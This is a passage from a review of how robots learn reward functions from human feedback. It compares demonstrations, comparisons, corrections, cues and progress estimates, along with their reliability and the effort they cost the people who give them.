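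To imitate human error, the researchers added random noise to the true rewards before producing the feedback. This mostly reversed comparisons between nearly equal stretches of behavior. For demonstrations, they shifted the recorded states and actions instead. Descriptions held up best, while reward functions learned from ratings and comparisons lost more of their accuracy. Moderate noise sometimes improved the agents trained on corrections, perhaps because it kept the network from fitting small differences between nearly equal pairs.

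The researchers tried to apply comparable noise to every kind of feedback, but some kinds are harder for people to give than others. The program also altered finished recordings instead of letting a clumsy agent act, so a small mistake in a demonstration never led to a bigger one.

An accurate reward function did not guarantee a good agent. On the ant task, learned rewards followed the true reward closely, but the agents performed poorly. On the humanoid task, the reward function learned from demonstrations correlated only weakly with the true one, but agents trained on it performed nearly as well as the experts. Studies that compare only the learned reward functions, as the first DemPref simulations did, could therefore rank kinds of feedback incorrectly.

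Combining kinds of feedback had mixed results. Averaging the predictions of all six networks matched the best single kind on the half-cheetah, but did no better than the average single kind on a two-legged walker. In earlier half-cheetah runs, every pair without corrections did better than either kind alone, while corrections, the weakest kind there, made combinations perform worse. But each network had learned from its own feedback, so a pair used twice as much feedback as a single kind, and the runs don't show that mixing teaches more for the same effort.

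### Judging how reliable each kind is

People may answer comparisons carefully and still give clumsy demonstrations, so a learner shouldn't trust both equally. Many earlier systems nevertheless fixed β, the reliability parameter of the Boltzmann model, at 1 for every kind of feedback. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied the effects of trusting all feedback equally and how to set β. Their simulated teachers gave demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, in which a person halts the robot partway, on grids of coloured cells.

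They estimated β by first having each teacher pursue goals that the learner already knew. Four known reward functions with five pieces of feedback each were enough. When teachers were very unreliable, the learner did much better with the fitted β than with β = 1, and about as well as with the true value. Fitting also helped with teachers who were short-sighted or noticed only the most intense moments, but not with teachers who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen.

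Overestimating β did far more damage than underestimating it, because a learner that sets β too high treats a person's slips as preferences, as in the tilted cup example in the first section.

Ghosal and colleagues also offer a proof that a low estimate of β is safe when the teacher is flawless, because her true reward function is then a best explanation of her choices at any β. This isn't true in general, because the proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which also depends on the reward function. For example, if she cares only about keeping a cup level, carrying it level and far from her is a flawless choice. But at every β above zero, the learner rates it more likely that she cares about both levelness and distance than about levelness alone. The advice to guess low is still sensible, but it rests on the simulations.

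The value of β also affects whether a demonstration or a comparison is more informative. Suppose there are 20 possible trajectories and four equally likely reward functions, each of which gives one point to a different trajectory and zero to the rest. Sixteen trajectories then score zero under all four functions. At β = 5, a demonstration yields 1.65 bits on average and the best comparison yields 0.47. At β = 1, the demonstration yields only 0.04 bits and the comparison 0.08, because about three quarters of demonstrations now show one of those sixteen trajectories, which a comparison can leave out.

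Ghosal and colleagues found the same reversal on their grids, even with equal β for both kinds of feedback. This result is a reason to doubt the rule that demonstrations should always come first, which Bıyık and colleagues defended with a theorem. A learner that overrates demonstrations requests too many of them and gives them too much weight.

Seven people also tried the grid task, giving five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers made the controls slippery to make demonstrating hard. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations and made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the learner chose which kind of feedback to ask for. The result supports calibration, but with seven people and deliberately bad controls, it can't show how reliable demonstrations usually are.

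### Dividing by cost or subtracting it

Ghosal and colleagues' learner did not account for the time and mental effort that each question takes. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) lets the designer specify how much time and effort each kind of interaction takes. Its algorithm measures the information expected from each kind on one scale, and chooses the kind and the specific question together.

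Suppose the robot expects 2 bits of information from a demonstration that takes 60 seconds and 0.6 bits from a comparison that takes 12 seconds. The comparison gives 0.05 bits per second and the demonstration 0.033, so a robot that maximises information per second requests the comparison. Comparisons become less informative as the robot learns. Once they yield less than 0.4 bits, it would switch to a demonstration, provided that the demonstration would still yield 2 bits.

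A robot can also subtract the effort from the information it expects to gain, as DemPref does when it decides whether to stop. One of the baselines in *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) does this to choose between a preference question and a request for a demonstration. Subtracting requires an exchange rate between information and effort, which the researchers had to tune. At 0.01 bits per second, the demonstration above scores 1.4 and the comparison 0.48, so the robot now asks for the demonstration. Dividing needs no exchange rate, but it doesn't show when to stop, because the score stays positive while there is anything left to learn. Under either rule, the robot will ask for too many demonstrations if its designer underestimates how tiring they are.

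### Saying which way to change an action

A relative cue, such as "more to the left", indicates which way a robot should change its last action but not by how much. In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict a person's cues. The network adjusts each action in the predicted direction, checks the result and repeats until the changes become very small. It can then replace the person and guide a learning agent towards rewards that the agent would seldom find by chance.

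A program gave the cues in most of the experiments. In a billiards game, 500 to 1,000 cues cut the training time by about a third. Achieving the same gain took five times as many right-or-wrong verdicts on single actions. For a four-legged robot walking to a goal past obstacles, 350 to 500 cues were enough, compared with almost ten times as many verdicts.

This is partly because most verdicts are negative. In billiards, the program accepted only shots within 5° of the correct direction. If it judged random shots, one in 36 would pass, and each verdict would carry about 0.18 bits of information. Late APRIL answers carry so little for the same reason. A choice between clockwise and anticlockwise carries about one bit, which roughly accounts for the difference in billiards. For the walking robot, the program accepted anything within 20°, so the same calculation explains only a factor of two.

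In billiards, demonstrations (here, the correct action for a given state) did about as well as cues. The walking robot needed only 50 to 100 demonstrations, probably because simply heading for the goal works well in that task.

The researchers then gave 500 cues themselves, choosing between "already optimal", "clockwise" and "counterclockwise". This took less than 40 minutes, or under five seconds per cue, and the resulting policy steered a real robot through obstacle courses with few collisions. At that speed, 350 cues take about 28 minutes. Demonstrating 100 directions would be faster if each took under 17 seconds, which seems likely when clicking on a map but less likely when steering a real robot.

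Cues worked best for small adjustments. Rotating the simulated robot's distance sensor by 15° lowered its success rate from 93% to 72%, and 500 cues raised it to 82%. Cues made things worse in a building with doorways and narrow corridors. When the network could change directions freely, success fell from 68% to 61% and collisions rose from 4% to 21%. A route planner with the same freedom succeeded 93% of the time, so there were better directions that the network hadn't learned.

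### Making the expert's effort the thing to minimise

Coactive learning usually measures regret. *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) instead measures the expert's work. Suppose a program plans a delivery route each morning and a dispatcher fixes it. There are too many possible routes for either to find the best one. The dispatcher can only make local changes, such as reconnecting two stretches of road, and she continues as long as a change improves the route by at least κ. C_t is the number of changes she makes in round t.

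The ordinary preference perceptron ignores this number. The cost-sensitive version multiplies its update by it, so the program learns more from a route that took ten changes to fix than from one that took two:

w_{t+1} = w_t + C_t × [φ(x_t, ȳ_t) − φ(x_t, y_t)]

The proof resembles the one for web search. It assumes that the program's route can't be improved by any single change under its own weights, and that those weights rank the dispatcher's finished route below the original. The squared length of the weights then grows by at most 4R²C_t² per round. Each of her changes is worth at least κ, so the product of the learned and true weights is at least κ × Σ C_t². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

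κ × Σ C_t² ≤ 2R‖w*‖ × √(Σ C_t²), and therefore Σ C_t² ≤ 4R²‖w*‖² / κ²

Since C_t is a whole number, the total number of changes is also at most 4R²‖w*‖²/κ², however many mornings she works. This is consistent with the result that regret can't shrink faster than 1/√T in general, because she leaves any flaw that no change worth κ can fix. She can therefore stop making changes and still be slightly dissatisfied every day.

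For the ordinary perceptron, Goetschalckx and colleagues give a weaker bound, under which total effort can grow like √T, but the same argument gives a stronger one. If she changes the route in M of the rounds, only those rounds lengthen the weights, so κ × Σ C_t ≤ 2R‖w*‖√M. Each of those rounds takes at least one change, so M is at most Σ C_t, and the total is again at most 4R²‖w*‖²/κ². The theory therefore gives no reason to expect less total effort from the cost-sensitive version.

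Their experiments, all with simulated experts, also gave mixed results. The cost-sensitive perceptron needed the least effort on simple path planning and on tours of 20 points. With four travellers sharing 40 points, it did best when the program lacked some of the expert's features and worst when it had them all. On Yahoo's search data, the ordinary perceptron did best. The researchers suspect that the first few problems, which need many changes, shift the weights too much. When they limited the expert to between 5 and 15 changes per ranking, the cost-sensitive version did almost as well as the ordinary one.

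This measure of effort leaves out the time spent inspecting. It assigns zero effort to a dispatcher who studies a route for five minutes and accepts it. Watching a robot's attempt may take longer than improving it.

### How researchers measure burden

In studies with people, researchers usually measure effort by recording the time, counting the inputs or handing out a workload questionnaire. Counts are the easiest to collect but can mislead badly because inputs vary in length. One cue for the walking robot took five seconds, while each piece of feedback for Baxter took about a minute. Ease ratings can also mislead, because they usually apply to single questions. The people who found DemPref's information-gain questions easier weren't rating the whole session, which included the wait between questions.

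The most common questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Researchers often adapt it, which makes scores from different studies hard to compare. *DexDirect* took a plain average of all six ratings. Vanc and colleagues left out time pressure and converted satisfaction with the result into a workload score by subtracting it from 8.

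An average workload score can also hide a tradeoff between mental and physical effort. In the *DexDirect* comparison, guiding the robot arm directly had an average workload of 2.01, against 3.08 and 3.81 for the two teleoperation systems. Mental demand was 1.77, down from 3.19 with the better teleoperation system, but people had to move the robot arm themselves. Someone with weak arms might reasonably choose teleoperation despite its higher average workload.

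The performance rating can also distort the workload score. If two people teach in exactly the same way but one robot learns badly, its teacher will probably rate her performance lower, which raises her workload score even though she did no more work. Short laboratory tasks may also be too easy to reveal differences in workload. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) tested whether people would find it less work to guide a robot arm by hand if the robot explained what it didn't understand. Workload was low in every condition, with no clear benefit from the explanations, and the researchers think they would need a more strenuous task to detect one.

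### Ratings, comparisons and estimates of progress

Simulated ratings are consistent by construction, but people have to keep their own scale steady from one attempt to the next, which seems to matter. In *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues (2023) had people teach a real robot to play cup-and-ball by swinging a ball on a string into a cup. Some people rated each attempt with stars, and others compared pairs of attempts. The robot learned faster from comparisons, but people's ratings of the experience didn't differ significantly between the two methods.

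The two systems also used different optimisation algorithms, which could have explained the result, but in a follow-up study the researchers traced the difference to the people's performance. Comparisons therefore taught more here without feeling easier, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the advantage.

In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate what percentage of a task a robot had completed. In one online study, two groups of 18 people watched a robot make tea. One group estimated its progress, and the other rated its behaviour from 0 to 100. The table gives the average answers at the last step.

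| What the robot did | Progress | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Made the tea perfectly | 91.5 | 95.1 |
| Dropped the cup onto the table but made the tea | 89.0 | 62.7 |
| Missed the stirrer and "stirred" without it | 61.3 | 23.1 |
| Missed the stirrer, then went back for it | 94.1 | 82.0 |
| Lost the cup at the start and carried on | 23.4 | 91.0 |

In the last row, people rated the robot's latest movements highly although it had no cup, but the failure was clear from the progress estimates. Unlike improvement judgements, progress estimates also show roughly how large a gain was, such as a rise from 23 to 61. But people gave almost the same estimate whether the robot put the cup down gently or dropped it. A robot that learned only from progress estimates would finish the tea but might never learn to handle the cup with care.

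Estimating progress didn't seem to take more work than giving ratings. In another online study, two groups of 20 people judged three simple tasks, taking 22 minutes on average to estimate progress and 23 to give ratings. None of the NASA-TLX workload scales differed significantly between the two kinds of feedback. But the Bayesian analysis was inconclusive, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

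The researchers then recruited 40 passers-by in a university building, who used a game controller to steer a robot arm and pour a topping on ice cream. Afterwards, they judged their own attempt at ten points in a replay. Estimates of progress varied much less between people than ratings did, with an average standard deviation of 11.6 against 25.5. Every failed attempt ended with an estimate below 90. This is good evidence that people can estimate progress consistently, but the researchers have not yet trained a robot on these estimates.

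### How a robot's competence changes its corrections

The amount and quality of feedback also depend on the robot. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people supervise an arm putting blocks into coloured holes, the task used in the timing research described earlier. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm whenever they liked. Without help, the robot would have succeeded on 16 attempts for half of the people and on 48 for the other half. The robot's paths also varied in legibility, meaning how early they revealed where it was heading.

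The first two rows of the table are the researchers' averages, and the other rows follow from them.

| | Incompetent robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people didn't correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Corrected attempts per person | about 43 | about 20 |
| Share of corrections that weren't needed | about 1% | about 23% |
| Share of uncorrected attempts that failed | about 26% | about 1% |

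People held the competent robot to a higher standard, although the researchers had expected them to trust it and miss its mistakes. When its path was legible or efficient, people stepped in with about 15% of the motion left, compared with less than 5% for the incompetent robot. Legibility had no significant effect on how accurately people predicted failure.

The last row contradicts the paper. Wang and colleagues report that 7% of uncorrected attempts were failures with the competent robot and 4% with the incompetent one, and they advise that learning algorithms trust silence less when a robot is competent. Those figures don't fit their other results. With the incompetent robot, people left about 5 of 48 failures and nearly all 16 successes uncorrected, so roughly a quarter of the uncorrected attempts were failures. With the competent robot, less than one failure per person went uncorrected,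 alongside more than 40 successes. Silence was therefore much weaker evidence of success when the robot was incompetent.

Unnecessary corrections waste effort but still show the robot the right hole, so they do less harm than missed ones. The study also found a weak positive correlation between the precision of corrections and the physical effort they took, which gives limited support to the common assumption that more precise corrections take more effort. Each combination of competence and legibility had only ten people, and some of the tests treated corrections from the same person as independent, which makes those results look more certain than they are.

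### Is improving easier than demonstrating?

The clearest support comes from *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026). Twelve people who answered preference questions about a robot's behaviour rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average, while 12 people in an earlier study who guided a robot by hand rated it at 31.7 (p = 0.002). The researchers found no evidence that the questions took more mental effort, but they could easily have missed a difference with groups this small. Comparing groups from separate studies also makes the results less certain.

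Some people can't physically give demonstrations. A person with paralysis may be unable to guide a robot arm by hand, just as an exoskeleton wearer can't demonstrate a comfortable walk. Other kinds of feedback can also take a lot of effort. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), users with paralysis watched videos of an assistive robot and found it much less work to comment in their own words than to compare pairs of settings. But the comparison method required them to judge every possible pair, which would mean 45 comparisons for ten settings. An algorithm that selected pairs carefully would have needed far fewer.

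The case is weaker for able-bodied people. DemPref's users didn't find comparisons significantly easier than demonstrations, and Mehta and Losey's participants didn't find mixed feedback significantly easier to give either. Demonstrating isn't always hard. In the ice cream study, 34 of the 40 passers-by succeeded on their only attempt after at most three minutes of practice. Effort also depends on the interface. In the *DexDirect* study, the workload of giving the same demonstrations was nearly twice as high with the worst interface as with the best.

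Most of this evidence concerns comparisons, which people can make without touching the robot. Correcting an arm by hand means handling the same joints that make demonstrations difficult, though for a shorter time. Spoken improvements don't require handling the arm, but the study in which most users preferred them to comparisons didn't compare them with demonstrations. As with Baxter, none of these studies timed the same people teaching the same robot to the same standard both by small improvements and by demonstrations.
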